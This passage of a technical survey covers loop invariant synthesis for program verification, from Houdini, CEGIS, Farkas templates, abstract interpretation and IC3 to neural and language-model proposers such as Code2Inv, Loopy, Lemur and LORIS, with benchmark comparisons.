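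This choice makes propagation harder. If the conclusion of a simple implication is out, so is its premise, but with two premises, at least one is out and the algorithm may have to wait to determine which. D'Souza and colleagues therefore run a small solver before labelling any leaf, to check that the label is compatible with all the Horn clauses and to find every other state whose label is then forced. They prove that the algorithm always returns a consistent tree if the clauses can all hold together and some available question separates each pair of states. It takes time proportional to at most h·n³ for h clauses and n states. In the two-thread example, it eventually finds x < y just before the first thread's addition and x ≤ y at every other point.

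### Houdini

There is an older and simpler method that never has to choose between the two ends of an implication. Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published it in 2001 as Houdini, an assistant for annotating Java programs. It starts with a large set of candidate conditions, takes all of them together as the guess, and deletes those that fail:

1. Delete every condition that is false at some initial state.
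2. Check whether the conjunction of the remaining conditions is preserved. If it is, stop.
3. If not, take the counterexample s → s′, delete every condition that is false at s′, and return to step 2.

For the running example, suppose the candidates are x > 0, x < 700, x ≠ 700, "x is even", "x is odd" and "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7". The initial state 3 eliminates "x is even". The step 3 → 10 then eliminates "x is odd". Among the states that satisfy the remaining four conditions, only 696 has a successor that violates any of them, and the step 696 → 703 eliminates x < 700. The other three conditions pass. The condition x ≠ 700 is not inductive by itself, but it survives because the remainder condition excludes 693. Without the remainder condition, Houdini would have ended with x > 0 alone, which is too weak.

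The procedure always terminates. When a check fails, the guess as a whole is false at the state in question, so the failed check deletes at least one condition. With k candidates, at most k checks can therefore fail. If no conditions are left, the guess is the empty conjunction, "true", which every step preserves.

The result is also the largest inductive subset of the candidates. Let D be any subset whose conjunction is an inductive invariant. No initial state violates a condition in D, so step 1 deletes nothing from D. Suppose all of D is still present when a counterexample s → s′ arrives. Then s satisfies D, because it satisfies every remaining condition. Since D is inductive, s′ satisfies it too, so step 3 deletes nothing from D. The final set therefore contains every inductive subset and is itself inductive. If it is too weak to prove the assertion, no conjunction of the original candidates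 can do so.

This argument also explains why Houdini can treat every implication as a positive label. Its guess is always at least as strong as any inductive conjunction of the candidates, so a state s that satisfies the guess is in every possible answer, and so is s′. But Houdini can only combine its candidates with "and". Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) note in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* that it can be extended to conjunctions of short "or" clauses by making every possible clause a candidate. The number of candidates stays polynomial if the clauses have a fixed maximum length.

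### When the loop ends

CEGIS must end if there are finitely many candidates, the proposer never submits one that conflicts with the data, and the verifier answers every query. This is because each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that produced it.

With infinitely many candidates, the loop can run forever. Suppose the proposer starts with x ≠ 700 and responds to each counterexample by excluding only that state. It excludes 693, then 686, and continues through 7, 0 and −7 without end, because preservation applies to unreachable states too. Choosing a different counterexample is not possible, since each guess fails on exactly one pair. If the proposer adds x > 0 to its guess, the process stops once it has excluded the hundred multiples of 7 from 7 to 700, and the result is a valid but very long invariant.

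Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, give three general ways to ensure convergence: finite candidate spaces, "Occam" learners that prefer simple candidates, and a new method based on orderings without infinite descent. For the Occam learners, suppose that some valid certificate has size n, that only finitely many candidates have size at most n, and that the proposer always submits one of the smallest candidates consistent with the data. A correct counterexample never rules out a valid certificate, so the proposer never needs to go beyond size n and runs out of wrong candidates after finitely many rounds. D'Souza and colleagues get a similar guarantee for an infinite list of questions by working with a finite part of the list and extending it when no consistent formula exists.

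These guarantees hold whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, but only if the chosen language can express a valid certificate and each guess fits all the data. Learned proposers often fail to meet the second requirement. A network can violate a condition even at a point it has trained on, and a language model given counterexamples as text may make poor use of them. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), the models repaired at most 16% of failed invariants.

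### How many queries it takes

A loop that is guaranteed to terminate is still impractical if it needs a billion solver calls. The number of calls depends partly on which counterexamples the verifier happens to find. In the sketch for 5x, x = 1 ruled out 31 of the 32 possible shifts. The input x = 2³¹ also refutes h = 0, but it rules out no other shift, because shifting it by one or more places gives zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

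Jha and Seshia study how the type of counterexample affects what a proposer can learn. In their model, the proposer has to identify an unknown set of numbers from an infinite family of sets. It receives a stream of the set's members, plus counterexamples, which are numbers its guess wrongly includes. They prove that always returning the smallest counterexample, rather than an arbitrary one, doesn't enlarge the class of families a proposer can eventually learn. They leave open whether it speeds up learning. A verifier that reports only counterexamples below a fixed bound is strictly weaker, since it can't reveal errors above the bound.

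Surprisingly, a proposer with limited memory can do better on some families when the verifier reports a counterexample only if it is smaller than some member that the proposer has already seen. The proposer can submit a set containing a single number that it knows to be wrong. The verifier reports that number only if a larger member has already appeared, so the proposer can use the response to recover information that it had no room to store.

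For finite families, Jha and Seshia prove that finding the correct candidate with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard. They also prove that the number of examples needed is at least the teaching dimension, which is the number that even a helpful teacher who knows the answer would need in the worst case. The teaching dimension can be almost as large as the family. For example, if the answer is either all of N points or all but one of them, a teacher can establish "all of them" only by showing every point. This lower bound does not carry over directly to certificates, because it assumes a single correct answer and a program usually has many valid invariants.

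Feldman and colleagues compare two kinds of query for finding invariants of systems whose state consists of true-or-false variables. In an inductiveness query, the proposer submits a complete candidate and the verifier checks whether every step preserves it, as in ICE. Hoare queries are more flexible. The proposer picks any two conditions α and β, and the verifier checks whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β.

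Even with Hoare queries, an algorithm needs at least 2ᵏ queries to decide whether a short invariant exists for some systems with 2k + 3 variables, however much computation it does between queries. It therefore cannot, in general, halve the set of remaining candidates with each query. The proof uses the fact that a failed query reveals only that one particular transition exists. After fewer than 2ᵏ queries, two systems can still fit all the answers, one with a short invariant and one that is unsafe.

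For some systems, though, Hoare queries save an exponential number of calls. In one example, a number with n bits starts at zero, and each step adds an even number to it. The property to prove is that its bits are never all 1. This holds because the number is always even, so its lowest bit is always 0. But n further variables determine which of the bits x₁, …, xₙ is the lowest, so the invariant has n clauses, each of the form "if xᵢ is the lowest bit, then xᵢ is 0".

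A simplified version of property-directed reachability (PDR), a leading algorithm in hardware verification, finds this invariant with about n² queries. Suppose it has to exclude a state in which x₁ is the lowest bit and equals 1. It starts with a full description of the state and tries to drop each detail in turn. It drops a detail if no state reachable in at most one step matches the remaining details. It can check this with a Hoare query that uses the initial states as α. In the end, only "x₁ is the lowest bit and x₁ is 1" remains. Excluding every state that matches this description gives one clause of the invariant and rules out exponentially many states.

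Feldman and colleagues prove that any algorithm restricted to inductiveness queries needs exponentially many of them on a class of systems that includes this one. These systems contain every transition that their invariant permits, so the verifier can choose from many counterexamples and may return unhelpful ones. It can return any counterexample that it could return for a system with fewer transitions. An algorithm that was fast on these systems would therefore be just as fast on those with fewer transitions, which include the hard cases from the general lower bound.

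Some families of formulas are exponentially hard to learn from implications but not from labelled examples. So when a candidate invariant fails the preservation check, the verifier has no label to return, and the implication it returns instead can be much less informative.

The lower bounds are for the worst case, in which the verifier returns the least helpful counterexamples, so they don't imply that PDR always beats ICE. They also apply only to proposers that learn about the program's steps solely from the verifier's answers, which excludes methods that analyse the program's text and language models that read the code. In the even-number program, for example, it is clear from the code that the program only adds even numbers.

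## Invariant synthesis without learning, and what learned proposers add

Long before neural proposers, there were tools that calculated invariants from a program's text. A learned proposer is useful only where it does better than they do. These older methods differ in what they can solve. One takes two steps to solve the program that starts with x = 3, repeatedly adds 7 and asserts that x is not 700, while a closely related method cannot solve it.

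### Templates and Farkas' lemma

The template method fixes the shape of the invariant and solves for the numbers in it. *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* (Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, 2003) uses the shape c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d ≤ 0, where the x's are the program's variables and the coefficients are unknown. Solving for the coefficients is difficult because the program's steps must preserve the inequality in infinitely many states.

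Farkas' lemma replaces these infinitely many checks with a search for a few numbers. Suppose a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Then another linear inequality follows from the system exactly when one can derive it by multiplying the given inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding the results and, if necessary, loosening the constant. For instance, adding x ≥ 3 and y ≥ x gives y ≥ 3.

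In the running example, the template is cx + d ≤ 0.

- Initiation at x = 3 requires 3c + d ≤ 0.
- Preservation requires that cx + d ≤ 0 imply c(x + 7) + d ≤ 0. By the lemma, there must be numbers μ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0 such that c(x + 7) + d = μ(cx + d) − λ for every x. Comparing the terms in x gives c = μc, so μ = 1 unless c = 0. The constants then give 7c = −λ, so c cannot be positive.

Setting c = −1 yields x ≥ d for any d up to 3. The strongest of these, x ≥ 3, does not exclude 700. Adding more inequalities would not help, because any set of linear inequalities on x alone describes an interval, and an interval that contains the reachable values 696 and 703 also contains 700.

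One way around this is to add to the program a counter k that starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass. The same method then finds x = 7k + 3, as a pair of inequalities, and an integer solver confirms that 7k + 3 is never 700. However, the method does not introduce k itself, so somebody has to think of adding it.

The method is complete for its chosen shape, meaning that over the reals, every inductive inequality of that shape is a solution of the constraints. In one of Colón and colleagues' examples, i starts at 2 and j at 0, and each pass through the loop either adds 4 to i or adds 2 to i and 1 to j. The solutions reduce to j ≥ 0 and i ≥ 2j + 2, which together imply every other inductive inequality of that shape.

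Products such as μc, which multiply two unknowns, make the constraints non-linear, and solving them exactly can take exponential time. Colón and colleagues could therefore treat only small and medium-sized programs, and solving for several inequalities at once was too complex for all but the smallest. Later work addressed both the solving time and the restriction to linear inequalities. *Scalable Linear Invariant Generation with Farkas Lemma* (2022) generates the invariants for each program location separately. *Affine Disjunctive Invariant Generation with Farkas’ Lemma* (2023) allows linear conditions joined by "or", and *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases*, by Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna, extends templates to polynomial equations.

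### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of sets of states instead of on single states. The descriptions come from a fixed family called the domain. After each pass through the loop, the analysis merges the new description with the old one and stops when a further pass adds nothing. The description is then a fixed point and therefore an inductive invariant.

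With intervals as the domain, the running example starts at [3, 3]. One pass gives [10, 10], and the smallest interval that covers both is [3, 10]. The next rounds give [3, 17], [3, 24] and so on without end. If a bound keeps moving, widening replaces it with infinity, which forces the analysis to terminate. The result here is [3, ∞), and another pass stays inside it, so the analysis has again found x ≥ 3.

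The congruence domain describes x either by an exact value or by a statement of the form "x leaves remainder r when divided by m". The analysis starts with exactly 3, and one pass gives exactly 10. These values differ by 7, so the tightest description that covers both is "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7". Another pass changes nothing, and 700 leaves remainder 0, so x can never equal 700 and the proof is finished. Widening is unnecessary because each time the description loosens, the new divisor m is a proper factor of the old one, and a number has only finitely many factors.

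The two runs used the same algorithm with different domains. If the assertion were "x is positive", intervals would prove it and congruences could not. An analyser can run several domains side by side, but someone must choose them before seeing the program.

An analysis can fail even with a suitable domain, because widening may discard a fact that the domain can express. Colón and colleagues give a program that starts with i = j = 1 and k between 0 and 1, where each pass adds 1 to i, adds k to j and subtracts 1 from k. A classic analysis over systems of linear inequalities misses the invariant i ≥ 1, while the template method finds it. They attribute the loss to j and k, which do not affect i.

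In exchange, abstract interpretation produces an invariant that needs no separate check. Each step covers at least the states that the program can reach, and merging and widening only enlarge the set, so the result is sound by construction, whereas a learned guess always needs a verifier. The user of an abstract interpreter therefore has to trust the whole analyser, unless a separate verifier checks its output as it would a learned guess.

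### Interpolation, IC3 and UAutomizer

A third approach derives the vocabulary of the invariant from failed attempts to reach a violation. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that A and B share. When A describes the beginning of an execution and B describes the rest, ending in a violation, the interpolant describes the states in between and shows why the violation cannot occur. Many solvers can extract an interpolant from their proof that A and B contradict each other.

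Kenneth McMillan turned this into a model-checking procedure in 2003. It adds the states in the interpolant to the starting states and repeats the query. If the set stops growing, it is an inductive invariant. If the enlarged set can reach a violation, the procedure restarts and looks more steps ahead.

For the running example, let A be the formula x = 3 and x′ = x + 7, where x′ is the value after one pass, and let B be x′ = 700. The formulas x′ = 10, x′ < 700 and "x′ leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" are all correct interpolants, but only the last leads directly to a proof. The interpolant the solver returns depends on which contradiction it finds.

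An invariant made only of comparisons between x and constants, like the very long one in the previous section, has to exclude all hundred multiples of 7 from 7 to 700. A reachable value lies between any two neighbouring multiples, so the invariant needs a hundred separate gaps. If the assertion used 700 million instead of 700, it would need a hundred million gaps, while the remainder condition would stay the same length.

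IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, is the original form of property-directed reachability (PDR), whose way of generalising a single bad state the previous section described. The full algorithm keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ is the set of initial states, and each Fᵢ includes at least every state that the program can reach in i steps or fewer. The algorithm takes a bad state in the last frame and looks for a predecessor in the frame before it:

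- If there is none, it excludes the bad state from the frame, together with as many similar states as it can.
- If there is one, the predecessor becomes the next target, one frame earlier. A chain of targets that reaches an initial state is a real violation.

When two neighbouring frames become equal, that frame is an inductive invariant. On a finite system, this always happens eventually if the property is true. With unbounded integers it may never happen, and whether it does largely depends on what counts as "similar". In the running example, the targets are 700, 693, 686 and so on, so a version that generalises only to ranges of numbers runs into the same hundred gaps.

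UAutomizer, the verifier inside Quokka, applies interpolation to one path at a time:

1. Choose a path through the program's text that ends in a violated assertion, without regard to the variables' values.
2. Query the solver on whether any values allow the program to follow this path. If so, the bug is real.
3. If not, compute interpolants for the points along the path. Together they form a small Hoare-style proof that nothing can follow it.
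4. Find all the other paths that the same formulas rule out, and remove them too. Stop when no path to a violation remains.

Loop invariants appear in the fourth step. The shortest path in the running example sets x to 3, skips the loop and requires x to equal 700. If the formula after the first statement is "x = 3", the proof covers only that path, and the tool must next consider one pass through the loop, then two. If the formula is instead the remainder condition, it still holds after x = x + 7, so the proof covers any number of passes and one round is enough. A good guess from a language model can therefore spare UAutomizer this path-by-path search.

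### Neural proposers before language models

All these methods depend on a vocabulary that someone fixed in advance or that comes from a solver's proof. Researchers hoped that a neural network could instead learn from the program what kind of condition to try.

*Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Si, Dai and colleagues, 2018) presents Code2Inv, which first turns the program into a graph. The nodes are pieces of syntax, and the edges record the syntax tree, the order of execution and the links between uses of a variable. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node that reflects the node's surroundings. A second network uses these vectors to build the invariant piece by piece, each time choosing a comparison such as y > 0 and whether to attach it with "and" or "or".

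There was no collection of correct invariants to train on, so Code2Inv uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A reward of 1 for a valid invariant and 0 for anything else would almost always be 0. The later version described in *Code2Inv* (Si, Naik and colleagues, 2020) instead rewards a candidate by the share of stored counterexamples it satisfies. Only a candidate that satisfies all of them goes to the solver, which either accepts it or returns another counterexample.

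One of the 2018 examples shows the kind of condition this can find:

```
x = -50;
while (x < 0) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert y > 0;
```

Here y may start at any value, even a negative one. The invariant is "x < 0 or y > 0", because x can reach zero or above only on a pass where y is positive. Code2Inv found it after 26 calls to z3, whereas LoopInvGen, a tool that enumerates candidate conditions, crashed after 1,119 calls.

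Of 133 small benchmark programs, Code2Inv solved 106, the decision-tree version of ICE 100, LoopInvGen 77 and a random search 73. In the 2020 experiments, Code2Inv's network starts with random weights on each program unless stated otherwise, so it learns only from its own failed guesses about that program. Pre-training sped up the search in a separate test, but this is rather weak evidence of transfer, because the test programs were copies of the training programs with renamed variables and some added statements.

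*CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, learns from executions. It runs the program on random inputs, records the variables at each pass through the loop, and fits a formula to the records. Gradient descent needs a score that changes gradually, but a logical formula is either true or false, so CLN2INV replaces truth values with numbers between 0 and 1. A comparison t > u becomes a smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 as t passes u, "F and G" becomes the product of the two values, and "F or G" becomes their sum minus their product. Training adjusts the coefficients until every recorded state scores close to 1. The system then reads off an exact formula and sends it to z3.

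For example, a loop starts with t = 10 and u = 0, and each pass subtracts 1 from t and adds 2 to u until t = 0. Fitting the template w₁t + w₂u = b to the recorded values yields 2t + u = 20, which proves that u ends at 20.

Ryan and colleagues removed nine of the 133 benchmark programs because each has a permitted input that violates its assertion. CLN2INV solved the other 124, in 1.1 seconds on average. With a limit of one hour per program, LoopInvGen solved 104 and Code2Inv 90. But CLN2INV also analyses the program's text to choose its templates, and without training it still solved 91. Simple heuristics thus solved about as many programs as Code2Inv on this benchmark, and training the network added the other 33.

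Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, report that OpenAI's reasoning models, paired with z3, solved all 133 programs, including the nine excluded ones. No sound check can accept an invariant as proof of a false assertion, so either the two groups used different versions or readings of these nine programs, or one of them made an error.

G-CLN, the successor to CLN2INV, learns which parts of the formula to keep (Yao, Ryan and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)*). It attaches an adjustable gate to each part, and training pushes the gate towards open or closed. Training also hides random terms from each part so that the network learns several simple equations instead of one complicated combination. For instance, a program that computes cubes needs the equations x = n³, y = 3n² + 3n + 1 and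 z = 6n + 6, which the network must build from 35 candidate terms.

G-CLN solved 26 of 27 programs with non-linear invariants, in 53.3 seconds on average. The unsolved program needs a cubic equation and the condition that a variable is odd, and Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the 165 candidate terms. They checked the invariants of four solved programs by hand because z3 does not support greatest common divisors. The older tool NumInv solved 23, but they say it treats some timeouts as successes, so not all of those results are proofs.

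All of these neural systems are still limited by their vocabulary. Code2Inv can produce only invariants that its grammar allows. Users can change the grammar in the 2020 version, but a grammar without a remainder operator leaves the hundred gaps in the running example. G-CLN can use a remainder function that the program calls, but the running example doesn't call one.

### How the families compare

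| Family | What it can express | Guarantee | Data needed | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with Farkas' lemma | Conditions of the chosen linear shape | Finds every inductive inequality of that shape over the reals, given enough time | None | No invariant of that shape suffices, or the solver ran out of time |
| Abstract interpretation | Whatever the domain contains | Always ends if widening forces it to; may miss invariants in the domain | None | The result is a true invariant but too weak |
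| Interpolation, IC3, UAutomizer | Formulas that the solver's proofs and generalisations supply | Can run forever on unbounded integers | None | A real violation, or no answer |
| Code2Inv | Whatever the grammar allows | None | Counterexamples from the solver | No answer |
| CLN2INV and G-CLN | Formulas over a chosen list of terms | Training reaches the best fit for conjunctions of linear equations; otherwise none | Recorded executions | No answer |

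The time per attempt varies greatly. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, LoopInvGen called z3 about 3,600 times per problem and took 45 seconds on average. Code2Inv made only 17 calls but took 267 seconds, most of it spent in its neural network. CLN2INV made 32 calls in about one second. Good guesses reduce the number of solver calls, but they save time overall only if they are quick to produce. Abstract interpretation does not make a sequence of guesses, and the template method poses one large problem that the solver may never finish.

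The user also learns less when a network fails, because a rejected guess may simply be a bad one. A weak interval is still a fact about the program that other tools can use, and a complete template search that finds nothing rules out all proofs that fit the template.

### Hybrids

The families fail on different programs, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Enhancing Loop-Invariant Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning*, Tsukada and colleagues (2021) trained the search heuristics of an existing symbolic synthesiser, PCSat. *A Machine Learning-based Invariant Generation Technique* instead uses a symbolic tool, Spacer, to supply counterexamples to a decision-tree learner.

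VerIbmc passes candidates in both directions between symbolic search and a language model. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built it around ESBMC, an existing verifier for C, and use the language model only when cheaper steps fail:

1. ESBMC tries to settle the program without help.
2. VerIbmc lists every comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the loop. ESBMC tests each one separately, and VerIbmc tries to prove the program with those that are inductive.
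3. A language model receives the program and the lists of proved, refuted and undecided conditions, and proposes an invariant. If the whole proposal fails, VerIbmc splits it into parts, keeps those that ESBMC can prove, and tries again with everything proved so far.

In one benchmark, x starts at 1 and y at any value. While x ≤ 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y < 10 when the loop ends. The second step finds x ≥ 1, which is too weak. The model might then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The full formula fails because y can start at any value, but the second conjunct, "x = 1 or x + y = 11", is inductive and is enough for the proof. On exit x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0.

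Testing the parts separately rejects a condition such as x ≠ 700, which is inductive only alongside the remainder condition. Houdini avoids this problem. VerIbmc can still use such a pair if the model proposes both conditions together, because VerIbmc tests the whole proposal before its parts.

The benchmark has 499 problems. ESBMC alone solved 114, the symbolic comparisons solved another 75, and 248 needed a language model. No configuration solved the remaining 62. With the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, VerIbmc solved 431. Adding ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt did not help and often made results worse, especially with smaller models.

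To measure what the symbolic help contributes, Pirzada and colleagues also ran a version without the second step and without the splitting of proposals. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, solved 307 problems with this reduced version and 342 with the full system, but GPT-OSS-120B improved only from 428 to 431. The full system's figures are the best of three runs, whereas the reduced version had one run. Llama's average over the three runs was 336, still a clear gain. GPT-OSS-120B solved 428, 431 and 428 problems, so its gain of three is within the variation between runs, and a strong model apparently finds the simple comparisons by itself.

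VerIbmc's lead over purely symbolic tools is larger. CPAchecker, the best of the three tested, solved 282 problems, 149 fewer than VerIbmc. But four collections of small numerical programs account for 140 of that 149-problem difference. Earlier researchers had partly restricted these collections to programs their own tools could read. On the fifth collection, 154 competition programs that include arrays, pointers and nested loops, VerIbmc solved 85 and CPAchecker 76. All five collections are public, so the language models may have seen some of the programs in training, and Pirzada and colleagues did not test for this.

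## Language models proposing loop invariants

A language model is not tied to a grammar or a list of terms, so it can propose conditions whose operators appear nowhere in the program. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023), in *Lemur*, give an example in which x is an unsigned 32-bit integer:

```
x = 0;
while (*) {
    x = x + 4;
    assert x != 30;
}
```

In the 2023 software verification competition, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar program, including UAutomizer, the overall winner. GPT-4 consistently proposed "x is divisible by 4", which is inductive and proves the assertion. The invariant holds even if x overflows, because 2³² is a multiple of 4. But the models of that time made many more wrong guesses than right ones, and much of the later research has been about how to handle the wrong ones.

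### From prompt to accepted invariant

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline, called Loopy:

1. The model receives the C program, including its assertion, and a request for loop invariants.
2. It returns a list of conditions in the annotation language of Frama-C, a verification tool for C.
3. Frama-C computes the proof obligations for the annotated program and passes them to SMT solvers. It does not look for invariants itself.
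4. If an obligation fails, Loopy takes another sample, prunes the conditions it already has, or returns the errors to the model.

With 15 samples per program, a longer prompt raised GPT-4's score from 237 to 293 of 469 programs. The longer prompt explained what an invariant is and suggested common patterns, such as bounds on each variable and implications for conditional code.

Some answers fail because of wrong line numbers or syntax errors, before their logic is checked. Wu and colleagues found that GPT models miscounted program lines, so they marked the permitted places with comments and had the model refer to those. In tests by Akhond and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B never followed the requested format. In the same tests, 73% of Mistral-large's answers were syntactically correct, compared with all of GPT-4o's. Syntax errors are easy to handle. Loopy deletes the offending condition,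 while the pipeline of Bharti and colleagues sends the model the solver's error message and asks for a correction.

### Using answers that are partly wrong

The simplest improvement is to check the guesses in a better order. In *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023) trained a ranker on correct and incorrect guesses. The ranker represents the problem and each guess as vectors. Training moves correct guesses closer to their problem and incorrect ones further away. The median position of the correct guess improved from 31 in random order to 4 for GPT-3.5, and from 5 to 2 for GPT-4. In the order of generation, the median for GPT-3.5 was 62, but sampling stopped at the first success, so the correct guess always came last. Reranking reduces the number of solver calls, but it cannot help if no guess is correct.

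Loopy can succeed even when no single sample contains all the conditions a proof needs. It pools the conditions from all 15 samples and prunes the pool with Houdini, which deletes failing conditions until the rest are inductive. With GPT-4 this raised the score from 293 to 383, and GPT-3.5 reached 370.

Lemur, a system by Wu and colleagues, starts from the goal and relies on the two checks that Quokka later used. If the goal follows from the model's guess, the guess becomes the next goal, and the model may propose further guesses to prove it. If the guess is false or too weak, Lemur has the model repair it, or backtracks and tries another. To guarantee that the search ends, Lemur limits the number of guesses per goal and requires each guess to refer to an earlier line than the goal it supports.

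Suppose the model's guess for the program above is "x is divisible by 4 and x < 30". The guess is false, because x can reach 32. Loopy handles it as follows:

1. Frama-C checks the two conditions separately. Divisibility passes, but x < 30 fails on the step from 28 to 32.
2. Houdini deletes x < 30. The remaining condition is inductive and proves the assertion.

Lemur takes a different route:

1. The verifier proves the assertion under the assumption that the guess holds.
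2. The guess becomes the goal, and the verifier refutes it.
3. The model receives the refuted guess and has to correct it. If it returns "x is divisible by 4", both checks succeed.

Loopy needs no further call to the model here, provided that the model listed the two conditions separately, as Loopy's prompt requests. Pruning does not help with the guess "x is even", because the condition is true and inductive but too weak, and Houdini can only delete conditions. Lemur would have the model strengthen it, and Loopy has a repair prompt for such cases.

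Lemur can also use some false guesses. Suppose a program sets a flag to 0 or 1 before a loop and never changes it. The guess "the flag is 0" is not an invariant, but within any one execution it is either always true or always false. If the goal follows both from the guess and from its negation, the goal holds in every execution.

Houdini joins conditions only with "and", but 44 of the 71 programs that Loopy failed on needed an "or". Many of these loops have several phases. In one of them, x and y rise together until x reaches 50, after which y falls, so the invariant needs a separate case for each phase. Clause2Inv addresses this problem. As *BALI* (2026) describes it, the model supplies only atomic clauses such as a > 1, and a symbolic search joins them with "and" and "or" until a combination passes the solver. LaM4Inv instead filters complete guesses. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis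 via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it discards false conditions using bounded model checking, which examines all executions up to a fixed length, and combines the rest. The remaining conditions may still fail in a longer execution, so a full check has to follow.

The number of possible combinations grows rapidly as clauses accumulate. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds the invariant one lemma at a time instead of searching for the whole invariant at once. Each lemma must hold at the start, be preserved by each iteration given the earlier lemmas, and exclude at least one known bad state. In the loop from the first section, which subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, the lemma "x never exceeds its starting value" is not inductive alone, but it is once the lemma y ≥ 1 is in place. If the model's clauses don't yield the next lemma,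 a decision-tree learner tries to supply it. LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones.

### Feedback, and models trained to reason

A language model's next guess may not fit the counterexamples found so far, so the form of the feedback matters. The weakest feedback is only that the guess was wrong. Loopy's repair prompt includes which obligation failed and advice for each case. For example, if the loop preserves a condition that is false at the start, the advice is to add a clause that makes it true there. Using 7 of GPT-4's 15 calls for such repairs raised the number of programs Loopy solved from 383 to 398. UAutomizer on its own solved 430 of the same programs, though Loopy solved 31 that UAutomizer did not.

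Akhond and colleagues measured repair separately, using 420 failed guesses for 210 problems. When the feedback named only the failed obligation, GPT-4o repaired 6% of the guesses and Mistral-large 4%. Adding the counterexample's variable values raised these rates to 16% and 7%. In one case, a guess failed at n = −1, and the revised guess handled that value but failed at n = −2. After several such repairs, the model returned to its original guess, which the first counterexample had already ruled out. Excluding one point at a time can also keep a CEGIS loop running forever, although such a loop retains its earlier counterexamples.

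The models did better at generating guesses than at repairing them, at least when they had many attempts. With 50 samples per problem, GPT-4o solved 40% of the 210 problems without guidance, 49% with written instructions and 76% with two solved examples of similar problems. Copying may explain part of the gain from examples, because an example can be nearly identical to the target problem. In the illustration that Akhond and colleagues print, the two have the same loop and starting values, and any invariant that proves the example's assertion also proves the target's. The highest figure, 78% for instructions and examples together, excludes the 53% of prompts that exceeded the length limit.

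Splitting the task did not help. When the model wrote a separate condition for each of the three obligations and then had to combine them, it solved at most 8% of the problems.

Models trained to reason at length before answering behave differently. Bharti and colleagues gave three of OpenAI's the 133 Code2Inv programs and up to five proposals for each, with Z3's counterexamples as feedback:

| Model | Solved on 1st proposal | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
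|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | – | – | – |
| o1-mini | 128 | 5 | – | – |
| o3-mini | 95 | 28 | 8 | 2 |

In 2023, Lemur with GPT-4 solved 107 of these programs, using 4.7 proposals on average. When o3-mini's first guess failed, its next attempt repaired the guess in 28 of 38 cases (74%). GPT-4o's repair rate was 16%, but on a different set of problems.

The perfect score is doubtful, partly because nine of these programs have false assertions, according to Ryan and colleagues. In addition, one of the accepted invariants that Bharti and colleagues print includes i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1, which cannot both hold at the start if size is negative. A sound check could accept it only if the program excludes negative sizes. The paper also prints the three negated obligations as a single query. If that query were used literally, every candidate would pass, because no state can both satisfy and violate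 the invariant. The query is probably shorthand for three separate checks, since Z3 did return counterexamples.

### LORIS: checking the model's reasoning

A counterexample identifies a state where the guess fails, but not the mistake that led to the guess. LORIS, the system of Li, Yan and colleagues, looks for the mistake. Their example has a positive integer m:

```
a = 0;
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++)
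    if (*) a = a + 1; else a = a - 1;
assert -m <= a && a <= m;
```

GPT-4o proposed −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. These conditions are inductive, but without an upper bound on j they do not prove the assertion. When the feedback was only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its bound on a with the assertion. The loop doesn't preserve the assertion, since a may equal m and then grow by 1.

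LORIS proceeds as follows:

1. It selects one failed obligation, here sufficiency.
2. The model writes a step-by-step proof of that obligation in ordinary language. In this case it argued that j > m when the loop ends, so j = m + 1, so a lies between −m and m.
3. A separate session of the same model translates each step into logical implications, such as "if j > m, then j = m + 1".
4. Z3 tests every implication, and also whether its premise follows from what the proof has established so far. This implication is false, for example when j = m + 2.
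5. The model receives the faulty step with an explanation and proposes new invariants. Here it added j ≤ m + 1, and Frama-C accepted the result.

After LORIS finds a faulty step, it treats that step's conclusion as known so that it doesn't also report later steps that fail only because they depend on it. LORIS does not check whether the steps form a complete proof. Li, Yan and colleagues chose not to have the model write proofs for a proof assistant, because such proofs often fail for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as a misapplied theorem.

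The translation is unreliable. In a sample of ten runs, the model translated 90 of 108 steps faithfully. It sometimes mistranslated the assignment "x = x + 1" as an equation, which no number satisfies. A bad translation can lead the model to try to fix an error that does not exist, but this only wastes a round, since Frama-C still checks every candidate.

The main test used 460 C programs, each with one loop and only numerical variables, and five runs per program. The first two columns of figures give the share of all 2,300 runs that succeeded:

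| Model | First attempt | Including feedback | Programs solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
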